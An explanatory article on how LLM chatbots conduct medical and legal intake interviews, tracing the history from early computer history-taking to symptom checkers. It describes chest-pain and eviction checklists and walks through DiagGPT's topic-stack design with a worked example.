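# How chatbots built on large language models lead people through medical and legal consultations

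## What it means to lead a consultation

A guided consultation is a conversation in which the system decides which questions need an answer before it gives a result. Chatbots built on large language models can hold such conversations about an illness or a legal problem. In the more familiar arrangement, the chatbot answers questions that the user asks.

Suppose someone types "my chest hurts, what is it?" A chatbot that answers at once will list possible causes, such as a heart attack, acid reflux, a strained muscle, a chest infection or anxiety, and advise calling an ambulance if the pain is severe. All of this may be correct, but a 25-year-old who moved a sofa yesterday would get the same answer as a 60-year-old smoker whose pain comes on when climbing stairs and fades with rest, and the two need very different advice.

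A system that leads the conversation begins with questions. If someone reports chest pain, it first asks whether the pain is there now, whether it spreads to the arm or jaw, and whether the person is sweating or short of breath. A worrying answer, which doctors call a red flag, ends the interview, and the system sends the person to an emergency service because nothing learned later could change that advice. Otherwise, it asks when the pain started, what brings it on, whether pressing on the ribs hurts, how old the person is, and what medicines they take. It offers possible causes only after these questions, and the most useful result may be an appointment the next morning.

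### The basic terms

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to continue any piece of text plausibly. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further to follow instructions and give replies that people rate well. The prompt is the text that goes into the model. It usually includes the developer's instructions, which the user doesn't see, as well as the conversation so far and the newest message. A turn is one message from the user and the reply to it. The model keeps nothing of the conversation between turns, so each prompt must include everything from earlier turns that the model needs for its next reply.

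Task-oriented dialogue is conversation aimed at completing a defined task, as opposed to open chat or single answers. In a simple case, booking a restaurant table, the task is complete once the system has the place, day, time and number of guests. *DiagGPT* (Cao, 2023), a paper on an early consultation system built on GPT-4, also classes medical and legal consultations as task-oriented dialogue. These consultations need a checklist, which is a list, fixed in advance, of the items the system must settle before the task counts as done. The dialogue state is the system's record of what it has asked, what the user has answered and what is still open.

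A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's complaint. Triage is the decision about where the patient should go for care and how soon. A doctor can make that decision before knowing the diagnosis. For example, a doctor who cannot yet tell whether a pain comes from the heart or the gullet may be quite sure that the patient should be in hospital tonight. Intake is the first interview, in which a clinic or law office collects the facts of a case.

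### What the professional knows to ask

In a first interview a doctor takes a history. The patient names the main complaint, and the doctor asks about its onset, course and severity, then about past illnesses, medicines, allergies, family and habits. The questions change as the doctor's suspicions change. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this routine in AMIE, a Google system that interviewed 100 patients of a Boston clinic before their appointments. In five phases, AMIE establishes who the patient is and what is wrong, takes the history, tests its provisional explanations, presents possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a doctor, and answers remaining questions. Before presenting the diagnoses, it summarises what it has understood and invites the patient to correct it.

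A lawyer's first interview works differently because legal rules determine which facts matter. A client who has lost a job may want to talk about how rudely the manager behaved, but the lawyer needs the date on the dismissal letter, the length of employment, the written contract and the reason given. The rules on dismissal depend on facts like these, and the time to bring a challenge may be short. The lawyer also has to find out which country's or state's law applies, who the other party is, and what the client hopes to get.

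The client cannot know that the date of the letter is crucial without already knowing the rule that makes it so. Patients have the same problem. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, point out that people who want to know the cause of their symptoms may not know what to share, whereas health professionals are trained and examined in history taking. People who write practice cases for doctors assume that patients may not know what to share. Baker, Perov and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, tested a symptom checker on cases in which the "patient" was to offer some facts in reply to an open question and reveal others only when asked directly.

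*What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) examines about 11,000 health conversations collected from public archives of chatbot use. The average user message was 24 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and 55% of the conversations ended after a single turn. Some of those users had asked a general question and got the answer they needed. Others wanted a diagnosis or a treatment. Such patients seldom give all the necessary details in a first message, as Paruchuri and colleagues note, so a conversation that ends after one turn usually lacks information the chatbot needs.

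### What people told a legal-aid chatbot

The clearest count of how often people leave out the facts of their legal problem comes from the Czech Republic. Between May and July 2023, Frank Bold, a group that runs a law firm and a free online advice centre, let the public put legal questions to GPT-4 through a web form. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (Kuk and Harasta, 2025) analysed the 3,847 queries that 1,252 people sent. It used a later model, GPT-4o, to sort the queries by whether the user had described any facts of their own situation. Users had done so in 1,153 queries, about 30%. The other 2,694 contained no such facts, and some were only one to three words long, such as "rent" or "divorce", like search engine queries.

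Many of the 70% of users who gave no facts didn't need to give any. Nearly 65% of the queries sought information about the law, and someone who wants to know what an easement is does not need to describe a house. The remaining 1,349 queries asked for advice on what to do. Only 1,153 of all the queries contained facts, so at least 196 of the requests for advice had none, and the number is higher unless every user who gave facts was asking for advice. These figures are rough because nobody checked GPT-4o's sorting, and Kuk and Harasta warn that another method could give quite different proportions.

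The form also took one question and returned one answer, so GPT-4 could not ask for the missing facts. Users could add them only by starting over with a new query, and 55% never sent a second one.

Some of the users who did give facts gave too many. They pasted in documents and whole email histories, with far more personal detail than a human lawyer would probably have needed. The longest query was 8,499 characters, while the median was 117. Kuk and Harasta suspect that these users did not know what was relevant and were afraid of leaving out something essential. If so, users who gave too little and those who gave too much both needed to know which facts mattered, and a system that asks for particular facts could help both groups.

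### From paper forms to language models

Attempts to take a patient's history without a doctor in the room are much older than chatbots. *The Cornell Medical Index* (Brodman and Erdmann, 1949) presented a form that patients filled in before the interview, so that the doctor began with the main facts. It had 195 questions in simple English on a four-page sheet, according to a companion paper by Brodman. Every patient got the same questions, so the doctor still had to follow up any surprising answers. Ten years later, *Interpretation of Symptoms with a Data-Processing Machine* (Brodman, van Woerkom and colleagues, 1959) described a computer program that drew diagnoses from symptoms, a task commonly thought to require intuition. The program only interpreted symptoms, and other researchers later had computers ask the questions.

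In 1965 Warner Slack, then a young doctor at the University of Wisconsin, had the idea of taking a medical history by having patients answer a computer's questions. In *Cyber medicine*, Slack (1998) recalled that the first patient, a man recovering from a heart attack, laughed and talked back to the machine when a question about hives appeared on the screen. *A Computer-Based Medical-History System* (Slack, Hicks and colleagues, 1966) reports a trial of the published system with 50 patients, who answered by pressing one of four keys. Each answer determined the next question. The computer took better histories of past allergies than the doctors had recorded, but it got less detail about patients' present asthma. The system covered only allergy, and with four keys patients could not give an answer that the programmer had not foreseen.

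Later programs were broader in scope. *Underutilization of information and knowledge in everyday medical practice* (Zakim, Braun and colleagues, 2008) compared computer-taken and doctor-taken histories for 45 patients in a Stuttgart hospital and concluded that a computer could take a more complete history than a doctor. But few such systems became part of routine care, according to *The Role of Health Kiosks in 2009*, a review of the field.

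Meanwhile, a team at the University of Pittsburgh was working on the diagnosis itself. In the 1970s it built INTERNIST-I, a program to help doctors with difficult cases across internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes how the program worked. It held profiles of more than 500 diseases. For each finding in a profile, the team had estimated how strongly it suggests the disease and how often patients with the disease show it. The program gave a disease points for the findings that the disease explained, and took points away for expected findings that were absent and for present findings that the disease left unexplained.

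The gap between the leading disease and its rivals then determined what happened next:

- With a lead of 90 points or more, the program concluded that the patient had the leading disease.
- With a lead of 46 to 89 points, it asked about findings highly specific to the leader, to confirm it.
- With two to four diseases within 45 points of the leader, it asked whatever would spread the scores furthest apart.
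- With five or more that close, it asked about findings common in the contenders, hoping that a few negative answers would eliminate some of them.

When the program ran out of useful questions, it left the diagnosis open and displayed the ranked list. So a program of the 1970s already had rules for choosing questions and for stopping, but it had no means of understanding a patient. A trained user had to enter the case in a fixed vocabulary of some 3,550 terms, and the program could not represent the order in which symptoms had appeared. In 19 hard published cases with a total of 43 major diagnoses, it made 17 correct definite diagnoses, compared with 23 by the hospital's doctors and 29 by the experts who had discussed the cases in print. Miller and colleagues judged it too unreliable for clinical use.

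Diagnostic programs reached the public as symptom checkers, apps that take a person's symptoms and return a ranked list of conditions with triage advice. Babylon, launched in Britain in 2017, was among the best known. Its model used probabilities to link risk factors to diseases and diseases to symptoms, and it asked the follow-up questions that would do most to confirm or rule out the diseases under consideration. Fixed rules for red flags overrode this process. But a session still began with the user picking symptoms from a standardized list, according to *Does an App a Day Keep the Doctor Away?*, a study of such apps.

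In the company's own test on 100 invented cases, Baker and colleagues found that Babylon listed the right condition 80.0% of the time, against an average of 83.9% for seven doctors. Its triage advice was safe in 97.0% of cases, against the doctors' 93.1%. The test is weak evidence of how Babylon would perform with real patients, because general practitioners played the patients and every case involved a condition already in Babylon's model. The health-informatics researcher Enrico Coiera added in *Paper Review* (2018), a critique of the study's first version, that a person had translated each case into terms Babylon recognised and may have supplied some clinical judgement in doing so. A layperson at home would have to do that translation alone. In a letter to *The Lancet*, quoted in MobiHealthNews' *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam*, Coiera and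 two colleagues saw no convincing evidence that Babylon would beat doctors in any realistic situation.

In 2019 the cancer doctor David Watkins used the symptom checker Babylon while posing as a 66-year-old woman with a painful breast lump. According to an article from the London School of Economics, Babylon asked whether the patient was pregnant or breastfeeding, then gave osteoporosis as one of the most likely diagnoses. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, a systematic review, reports a test in which 23 other symptom checkers gave appropriate triage advice in 57% of cases.

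From about 2018, researchers tried to get programs to learn from data which questions to ask. In the most common method, reinforcement learning, a program practises on a simulated patient and earns rewards for useful questions and correct diagnoses. At each step it either asks about one more symptom or gives a diagnosis. According to the survey *From Triage to Discharge* (2026), the rewards need careful engineering, training is often unstable, and the method can need a great deal of data. The programs also covered few diseases. According to *Scalable Online Disease Diagnosis via Multi-Model-Fused Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2022), one system learned to distinguish four diseases in one dataset and five in another, and a later one covered only 90. *A Benchmark for Automatic Medical Consultation System* (2022), which allowed each program ten exchanges with the simulated patient, found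 that the programs' ability to find symptoms and the accuracy of their diagnoses were both still far from acceptable.

Large language models removed the barrier that had stopped all of these earlier systems. From 2023 a user could describe a problem in ordinary words, on almost any subject, and get a fluent reply. The models of that year were weaker at running an interview. Cao cites an evaluation in which they were worse than small specialised programs at explicitly tracking the state of the dialogue, and Paruchuri and colleagues point to studies in which models given only part of a case were poor at asking for the rest. AMIE shows how much models have improved since then. The version used with the Boston patients ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model with no extra medical training. Its developers supplied the phases, the prompts, and a running record of the patient summary, the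 working differential diagnosis and the gaps still to fill.

### The steps of the task

Before any conversation starts, somebody has to list the facts the system must establish about chest pain or a dismissal, and word the questions so that a frightened or angry person will understand them. During the conversation, the system has to keep track of where it was when the user changes the subject, perhaps to ask about a tablet halfway through the questions about pain. It also has to choose which question to ask next, since nobody will sit through all 195. At some point it must either determine that it has reached sufficiency, the condition in which the facts gathered settle the answer without guessing, or report that it cannot reach it.

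Legal consultations follow the same steps, but the place and date can decide the case, and the other side has its own account of events. In either field, many conversations should end in a handover, in which the chatbot transfers the facts it has gathered, and responsibility, to a doctor, a lawyer or an emergency service. Developers can rehearse these consultations cheaply with simulated users, which are language models playing the patient or client, but only trials with real people can show whether the consultations help them.

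## Writing the checklist and wording its questions

Whoever writes a checklist begins with the document the consultation must produce, which is a medical history for a doctor or a case summary for a lawyer. The case summary states who the parties are, what happened on which dates, which papers have arrived and what the client wants. A fact belongs on the list if the doctor or lawyer would otherwise have to ask for it again.

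The author then takes the items from a written standard, so that the list does not depend on one person's memory. For chest pain, the standard is a clinical guideline, such as the American Heart Association's (2021), which recommends that a focused history include the characteristics and duration of the symptoms, the features that accompany them and the patient's cardiovascular risk factors. For a legal problem, the author works from the elements of the claim, the facts that one side must prove to win. A landlord who wants to evict a tenant for unpaid rent must typically prove that a tenancy exists, that rent was due and not paid, and that the tenant received proper notice. Each element and each common defence becomes an item on the list.

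Next, the author marks each item as required, conditional or red flag. The system must get an answer to every required item in every conversation. It asks about a conditional item only if an earlier answer makes it relevant, so it never asks a non-smoker how many cigarettes he smokes. Red-flag items come first because they can end the interview.

Every item also needs an answer format, such as yes or no, a date, an amount or a choice from a list. Each format should also allow "unknown" and "declined". Someone who never met his father may not know whether his father had heart disease, and a system that doesn't accept "unknown" will either keep asking or record a "no" that he never gave. *Computerized history-taking improves data quality for clinical decision-making* (Zakim, Brandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes CLEOS, a program that interviewed patients with chest pain on a tablet in a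 Stockholm emergency department. For some questions, it offers "uncertain" as well as "yes" and "no".

The last step is to write a rule for when the item counts as settled. For onset, requiring the record to hold a date or a number of days is better than requiring only that the system has asked, because the patient may have replied "a while ago". For most items, "unknown" and "declined" also count as settled, since a third attempt is unlikely to get further. The safe choice for a red flag is to ask once more in other words and then treat any remaining doubt as a yes.

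### A checklist for chest pain

The American College of Cardiology counts discomfort in the shoulders, arms, neck, back, upper abdomen or jaw as possible heart pain, so item 3 in the ten-item list below has to include all of those places. *Chest Pain Evaluation*, the AAFP's summary for American family doctors, defines acute pain as pain that is new or has changed in pattern, intensity or duration, and item 5 follows that definition. Item 9 comes from NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England and tells doctors to consider past heart disease, earlier treatment and earlier tests.

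| No. | Item | Kind | Form of answer | Settled when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pain now, and how strong | Red flag | Yes or no; mild, moderate or severe | Both parts have an answer |
| 2 | Sweating, shortness of breath or faintness with the pain | Red flag | Yes or no for each | Each of the three has its own answer |
| 3 | Where the pain is and where it spreads | Red flag | Areas of the body | The record holds a site, and an area of spread or "none" |
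| 4 | When it began and how long it lasts | Required | Date or time; minutes, hours or constant | The record holds a start and a duration |
| 5 | Whether it is new or has changed | Required | New, changed or the same as before | The patient has chosen one |
| 6 | Whether exertion brings it on | Required | Yes or no | The patient has chosen one, or "unknown" |
| 7 | After "yes" to 6: how much effort it takes, whether it now takes less, whether rest helps | Conditional | An example of the effort; yes or no | All three parts have an answer |
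| 8 | After "no" to 6: whether breathing in, moving, pressing on the ribs or eating changes it | Conditional | Yes or no for each | Each of the four has its own answer |
| 9 | Past heart disease, treatment and tests; current medicines | Required | List or "none" | Each part has an entry |
| 10 | Age, smoking, diabetes, blood pressure, cholesterol, heart disease in the family | Required | Number; yes or no | Each part has an entry or "unknown" |

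The checklist branches at item 6. *Use of Self-Reported Computerized Medical History Taking for Acute Chest Pain* (Brandberg, Sundberg and colleagues, 2021) uses the traditional description of angina, the pain of a heart that is short of blood, as pain in the centre of the chest that is brought on by physical or emotional exertion and relieved by rest or a nitrate medicine. A "yes" therefore leads to questions about effort and rest. A "no" leads to questions about other causes because, according to the doctors' reference site GPnotebook, stable angina is unlikely if the pain is unrelated to activity or starts on breathing in. "Unknown" leads to both sets of questions.

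The system asks items 9 and 10 whatever the answer to item 6, because a heart attack can begin at rest. In the Stockholm emergency department, only 44 of 410 patients told CLEOS that their pain had begun during physical activity. The order of the questions also matters. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that asking in the wrong order made models' final answers less accurate, even when the models had obtained every necessary fact.

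A clinician would have to set the exact thresholds for items 1 to 3 before anyone used this list.

### A checklist for a tenant facing eviction

Eviction law varies by country, state and sometimes city. A general checklist can therefore specify which facts to collect, but a lawyer has to adapt it to local law and decide what follows from the answers.

| No. | Item | Kind | Form of answer | Settled when |
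|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the landlord has locked the tenant out, or there is a date for removal | Red flag | Yes or no; date | The record holds "no", or "yes" with a date |
| 2 | Where the home is | Required | Country, state and city | The place determines which law applies |
| 3 | Which papers have arrived | Required | None, landlord's notice, court papers or court order | The tenant has copied out the heading or sent a photograph |
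| 4 | After court papers or an order: hearing date, deadline for a reply, any reply already sent | Conditional | Dates; yes or no | The dates come from the papers themselves |
| 5 | After a notice: its date, how it arrived, when it tells the tenant to leave | Conditional | Dates; by hand, post, email or other | All three parts have an entry |
| 6 | The tenancy: start, end, written or spoken agreement, private or public landlord | Required | Dates; choice from a list | Each part has an entry or "unknown" |
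| 7 | The landlord's reason | Required | Unpaid rent, broken term, end of lease, other or none given | The tenant has chosen at least one |
| 8 | After "unpaid rent": the sum claimed, the sum the tenant accepts, payments since the notice | Conditional | Amounts and dates | Each part has an entry or "unknown" |
| 9 | Serious disrepair, or complaints the tenant made before the notice | Required | Yes or no; dates | A "yes" has a date and a short description |
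| 10 | Who lives in the home, and what the tenant wants | Required | Free text | The record holds an aim, such as staying or gaining time |

The main branch is at item 3. If the tenant has received court papers, the system asks for the dates before it asks about the rent, because court papers usually set a deadline and a tenant who misses it may lose without a hearing. If the tenant has only the landlord's notice, the system asks for details that could show a fault in the notice. A tenant who has received both gets both sets of questions. The system needs more than the tenant's own description of the papers to settle item 3, because a frightened person may mistake any official-looking letter for a court order.

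Items 5, 6 and 8 cover the elements the landlord has to prove. Item 9 covers possible defences, since some places forbid eviction in retaliation for a complaint and some let tenants deduct the cost of disrepair from the rent.

### A history in thirteen subtasks

Cao's DiagGPT loads its medical checklist into the conversation as a series of topics. *From Passive to Proactive* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that interviews patients before they see a doctor and divides the work further, into 13 subtasks. Two choose the hospital department and then the speciality within it. Six cover the present illness: onset, main symptom, progression, accompanying symptoms, earlier tests and treatment, and general condition. The other five cover past diseases, vaccinations, operations and injuries, blood transfusions, and allergies. The system also writes a one-line statement of the main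 complaint and revises it as the conversation goes on.

Six language-model agents, each with its own instructions, share the job. After each reply from the patient, the Recipient updates the medical record. The Monitor scores every open subtask from 0 to 1 for clinical validity and completeness, and closes those above 0.85. The Controller picks the next subtask, the Prompter turns it into instructions, and the Inquirer writes the question. The Triager recommends a department until the triage task is complete. Two more agents, used only for testing, play the patient and grade the result.

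Yu and colleagues tested the system on 1,372 Chinese health records, with a model playing each patient. The system chose the right department out of nine in 87.0% of cases and the right speciality out of 35 in 80.5%. Accuracy was 94.8% for eye complaints but 65.2% for psychiatry, where most errors sent the patient to neurology. The system completed 98.2% of subtasks when the Controller chose their order and 93.1% when it followed a fixed order based on clinical importance. Eighteen doctors rated the histories from 40 consultations, giving the three parts of the history average scores between 4.48 and 4.69 out of 5.

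The triage results may overstate how well the system performs. To build the test set, Yu and colleagues ran their own triage model over 2,263 records and automatically kept those where it agreed with the recorded department. Medical professionals reviewed the rest, and 891 records were dropped during the process. The set may therefore contain a larger share of easy cases than a hospital would see. The 0.85 threshold is also a rough substitute for separate settlement rules. It came from early trials and clinical advice, and nobody tested other values systematically.

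The doctors' ratings have a different weakness: each doctor saw only five of a consultation's 20 turns. In the published example, the finished history of a man with neck pain records that he has had no operations and has no known allergies, but the printed excerpt includes no question about either. The history also dates the sudden movement that set off a cramp to "one day ago", while in the excerpt the patient says it happened when the pain began, half a month earlier. Turns missing from the excerpt might explain both entries, but the nine doctors who rated this history could not check, and all nine gave its section on past illness full marks.

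### Fixed lists and questions written on the spot

A fixed list guarantees that the system asks what is on it. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a fixed tool with a language model that wrote its own questions. The fixed tool was Ubie, a Japanese symptom checker that asks multiple-choice questions along set branches. The model was Qwen3-14B, a small open model, limited to 15 turns. Six volunteers played patients in 66 textbook-style cases, and three doctors checked how many of the relevant facts the system had asked about in each interview.

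| Share of relevant facts covered | Ubie | Model with detailed instructions and reasoning | Model with short instructions, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts | 51.1% | 72.3% | 54.0% |
| Main complaint | 62.6% | 79.0% | 60.4% |
| Past illnesses | 94.7% | 93.0% | 45.6% |
| Family history | 3.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% |
| Work, habits and social life | 11.4% | 45.3% | 21.1% |

Ubie almost always covered past illnesses and almost never covered family history. With short instructions and no reasoning, the model did hardly better overall than the fixed tool. Detailed instructions helped but did not ensure full coverage. When the researchers turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning, its coverage of family history was 7.1%, even though the instructions told it to ask. The turn limit may have ended some of those interviews before the model reached that topic. Under social history, the instructions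 mentioned only smoking and alcohol, which partly explains the low figure in the last row.

A model that is given the complete form and left in charge can still miss questions. In *Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested three models this way on the forms that hospitals use to check on patients after treatment. All three handled ten questions well enough. On a form of 53 questions with skip rules, they repeated questions, missed items, took wrong branches and ended early. GPT-4.1 never finished a simpler 45-question form within the 80 turns allowed. Liu and colleagues then built a version in which a program kept the form and chose each next question, while the model only worded the questions and extracted the answers. Its accuracy stayed high on all three forms, at least with simulated patients. Newer, stronger models may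 make these mistakes less often, but a program that holds the list can check for missing items whichever model words the questions.

A middle course is to let the model choose among questions that people have already approved. In *Adaptive Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Field Recovery*, Gui, Zandi and colleagues (2026) collected 655 questions from a psychiatric department, whose clinicians had advised against letting the model invent its own because they could be unsafe or misleading. Each interview allowed 20 questions to establish ten yes-or-no facts. Random questions recovered 51.7% of the facts, a fixed form in a clinically sensible order recovered 84.8%, and a model that picked each question based on the conversation so far recovered 95.4%. Most of the gain over random questions therefore came from using a sensible list.

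The gap between the form and the model was widest with patients who were guarded and brief. The form recovered 59.5% of the facts from these patients and the model 89.0%, because the form asked about each topic only once, while the model could try again. The comparison favours the model somewhat, since it received a running list of the facts still missing. The four patient cases were also invented, and GPT-4o played the patients, chose the model's questions and scored the results.

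Other designs also put a fixed structure around a flexible conversation. *Using Medical Algorithms for Task-Oriented Dialogue in LLM-Based Medical Interviews* (2025) describes a graph of questions for emergency departments. The graph expands or shrinks with the patient's answers. *DIAGLINK* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the conversation within a semi-structured template.

A model can also draft the list before any patient arrives. In *From EMR Data to Clinical Insight* (Ding, Leng and colleagues, 2025), a model broke hospital records into single dated facts, linked causes to effects, grouped the typical courses of each disease, and then wrote a questionnaire for the disease. These questionnaires covered more of the key facts than ones written by hand and took less time to produce. But a list drawn from doctors' records will miss facts the doctors didn't write down, and doctors leave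 out a great deal. In the Stockholm study, doctors recorded no usable site of pain for 213 of 410 patients and, for 224, did not record whether the pain spread. A model's draft therefore still needs checking against a guideline.

### Wording the questions

Asking several things at once saves time. Liu and colleagues noticed in recordings of real follow-up interviews that staff often combine related questions, and their system did the same. Combining questions cut the number of turns by 64% on the shortest form and by 28% on the longest. Patients may answer only one part, so the system asks again about any item without an answer. If a patient responded to item 2 of the chest-pain list by mentioning only sweating, it would ask again about breath and faintness. Thawinwisan and colleagues limited their model to one question per message, but neither team compared the two styles with real patients.

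Open questions should generally come before closed ones. The best evidence comes from human doctors. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1987 study by Roter and Hall in which doctors interviewed actors playing patients and drew out only about 55% of the information that experts thought important. The amount disclosed correlated more strongly with open questions (0.72) than with closed ones (0.37), though better interviewers may simply have used more open questions. Gui and colleagues put yes-or-no questions first in most parts of their fixed form, and it still performed well with talkative patients. Red flags are an exception because the system needs a clear yes or no about them within the first minute.

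A leading question, such as "It doesn't hurt when you breathe in, does it?", suggests its own answer. An open version would be "What happens to the pain when you breathe in?" Yu and colleagues instructed their agents to avoid leading questions, but they had no separate check to catch one before it reached the patient, and they did not measure how often the agents still asked them. None of these studies tested how much leading questions distort people's answers to a chatbot.

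Plain wording has had more practical attention. The questions in CLEOS are written for someone with an American sixth-grade education (about age 12). After they were translated into Swedish, staff tried them on a representative group and corrected the wording that caused trouble. The program uses pictures where possible, so patients show where it hurts by tapping on a drawing of the body, and all 410 entered a site. Nobody tested a version with harder words for comparison. A language model can simplify questions during the consultation, but it may also change their meaning. Liu and colleagues counted altered questions among the errors of all three models.

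Before a sensitive question, the system can explain why it is asking: "Some places protect families with children from a quick eviction. Who lives with you? You can skip this." This courtesy seems likely to help, but none of these studies tests it. Brandberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients were more willing to share sensitive information with a computer.

Reading the answers back gives the user a chance to correct them. Google's AMIE does this, though no trial has measured the effect of this step alone. The case for it is that patients' answers often differ from their medical records. Of the Stockholm patients whose doctors had recorded pain spreading to the jaw or neck, 80% told the computer they had no such pain. *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out* reports that records and patients' answers agreed well on risk factors such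 as diabetes but only poorly to moderately on what the pain was like. Neither study can establish which version was right, which is a good reason to show the patient what the system has written.

### How faults come to light

The most dangerous fault is treating a vague answer as complete. Shi and colleagues compared six psychiatrists and psychologists with ten runs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on simulated psychiatric patients. The model identified a safety concern in nine of its ten interviews, and the clinicians did so in three of six. But in six of its interviews, the model changed the subject after a disclosure without acknowledging it. When it asked one patient about thoughts of self-harm, the patient replied "not really" and spoke of being tired of everything. The model then asked about concentration. A clinician who got a similar reply kept asking about it for six turns.

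Shi and colleagues also found that the final records contained answers about topics nobody had raised, 2.5 times as often per session for the model as for the clinicians. All of these answers were "no", and nearly all were correct because "no" is the usual answer to such questions, so a simple accuracy score would hardly reveal the problem. A system can prevent it by marking an item as answered only when it can attach the user's own words. Gui and colleagues use a similar safeguard when they score interviews. The scoring model must supply a quotation and a confidence rating with each answer, and they discard any answer rated below 0.8.

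When a checklist is missing a branch, people who gave the same earlier answer all have the same gap in their records. CLEOS failed to ask six patients whether their pain spread, because a programming error made it skip that question when patients reported no pain in the front of the chest. Heart disease would be easy to miss in these patients, since pain in the back or upper abdomen can also come from the heart. Developers can find such errors before launch by running an invented case through every branch and looking for blanks. Other faults appear only in use. Some patients tapped the "send" button repeatedly, which disrupted the order of CLEOS's questions until the developers fixed the problem.

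If the list is too long, people stop partway. Brandberg and colleagues followed 500 of the Stockholm patients through an interview in 14 parts. The first part, on the main complaint, was finished by 408 patients, the second by 339 and the third by 291. Only 148 completed the whole interview, which took a median of 64 minutes. Of those who stopped, 29% did so because the hospital discharged them and 27% because they were tired. Patients over 70 finished less often. *User experience of self‐reported computerized medical history taking for acute chest pain* reports telephone interviews with 54 participants, most of whom were positive about the program, though some found it long.

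The team had expected this, so the program asked about the pain and then about the main risk factors before anything else, as *Are medical history data fit for risk stratification of patients* explains. As a result, 352 of the 500 patients, or 70%, gave enough information for a standard heart-risk score, in a median of 23 minutes. The two checklists above also put the most important questions first, so a tenant who gives up after item 5 has still told the lawyer where the home is, which papers have arrived and how much time is left.

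## Keeping track of topics as the conversation moves

People rarely follow the order of a checklist. When the system asks where the pain is, a patient may reply with a question about a new tablet. A tenant looking for the date on a notice may stop to ask whether the landlord can keep the deposit, then return to the notice three messages later. People also change their answers, because they misspoke or because the facts have changed. For example, a pain that was absent at the start of the conversation may come back before the end.

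When the user interrupts with a question, the system should answer it and then return to the item it left open. It should not ask for a fact that the user has already volunteered under another heading. When the user corrects an answer, the system has to change whatever depended on the old one. For example, if a tenant describes a letter as the landlord's notice and then sends a photograph that shows a court's heading, the system has to switch to a different branch of the eviction checklist.

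The prompt contains everything the user has written, but nothing in that text marks which topics are still open. Either the model works this out again at each turn, or another part of the system has to store it.

### The topic stack in DiagGPT

DiagGPT, the consultation system that Cao built on GPT-4 in 2023, stores the open topics in a stack, a list in which a program adds and removes entries only at the top. The top entry is the current topic. If the user raises a new topic, DiagGPT adds it to the top and puts the others on hold.

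DiagGPT has four modules, the Topic Manager, Topic Enricher, Chat Agent and Context Manager. Each is a language model with its own instructions. A turn goes as follows:

1. The Topic Manager reads the user's message, the conversation so far, the stack and a list of permitted actions. It writes a brief comment on what should happen next and picks one action.
2. An ordinary program function carries out that action on the stack.
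3. The Topic Enricher takes the top entry, which may be as bare as "Duration of symptoms", and expands it into an instruction that fits the conversation. Checklist topics usually become instructions to ask the user something, and topics the user has raised become instructions to answer.
4. The Chat Agent writes the reply, with the earlier conversation supplied by the Context Manager. When it answers a question, its instructions call for a general answer, suggestions for this user's situation, and a question that would help it answer better.

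The Topic Manager has five basic actions:

- **Load** puts the whole checklist on the stack.
- **Create** puts a new topic on top when the user raises one.
- **Finish** removes the top topic when the system considers it closed or the user no longer wants to discuss it.
- **Stay** leaves the stack unchanged because the current topic needs more discussion.
- **Jump** brings a topic from lower down to the top.

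Since the Topic Manager may take only one action per turn, Cao added combined actions, such as finishing one topic and creating another at once. DiagGPT also deletes a topic the user raised if nobody returns to it for several turns. Checklist topics are exempt, so a long digression cannot remove a required question.

The Topic Manager's instructions describe a plain stack, in which the last entry to go in is the first to come out. The current topic is the last one in the list, and the next is the second to last. The paper calls this order "first-in, first-out", which is how a queue works, though Cao adds that the structure doesn't follow the rule strictly. Anyone building such a system has to load the checklist in reverse, or the consultation will begin with its final item.

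### Six turns about chest pain

The trace below applies Cao's actions to the ten-item chest-pain checklist in the previous section. The numbers refer to checklist items, with the top of the stack on the left. Items 7 and 8 are missing because the system needs them only after an answer to item 6. DiagGPT has no action for conditional items, so a developer would have to add one.

| Turn | Patient's message | Action | Stack afterwards | System's reply |
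|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I've been getting chest pain." | Load | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 | Asks whether the pain is there now and how strong it is |
| 2 | "Not right now. It was mild this morning." | Finish | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 | Asks about sweating, shortness of breath and faintness |
| 3 | "No sweating, and I wasn't breathless or faint." | Finish | 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 | Asks where the pain is and whether it spreads |
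| 4 | "Could it be the new tablets I started on Monday?" | Create | Tablets, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 | Gives a general answer and asks what the tablets are |
| 5 | Gives the name and dose | Stay | Tablets, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 | Answers for that particular medicine |
| 6 | "OK, thanks." | Finish | 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 | Asks again where the pain is and whether it spreads |

The stack's main purpose is to bring the chatbot back to unanswered questions, as it does here. The patient ignored the question about where the pain was and talked about tablets for two turns, and then the chatbot repeated the question. If the patient had gone back to the pain in turn 5, the Topic Manager could have jumped to item 3. The topic of tablets would then have moved down the stack, and the program would have deleted it if nobody mentioned it again.

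The trace also shows a weakness in the stack, which holds only the names of open topics and cannot store answers. In turn 5 the patient named a current medicine, which is part of item 9. When item 9 reaches the top, the system will repeat the question unless a model detects the earlier reply in the conversation.

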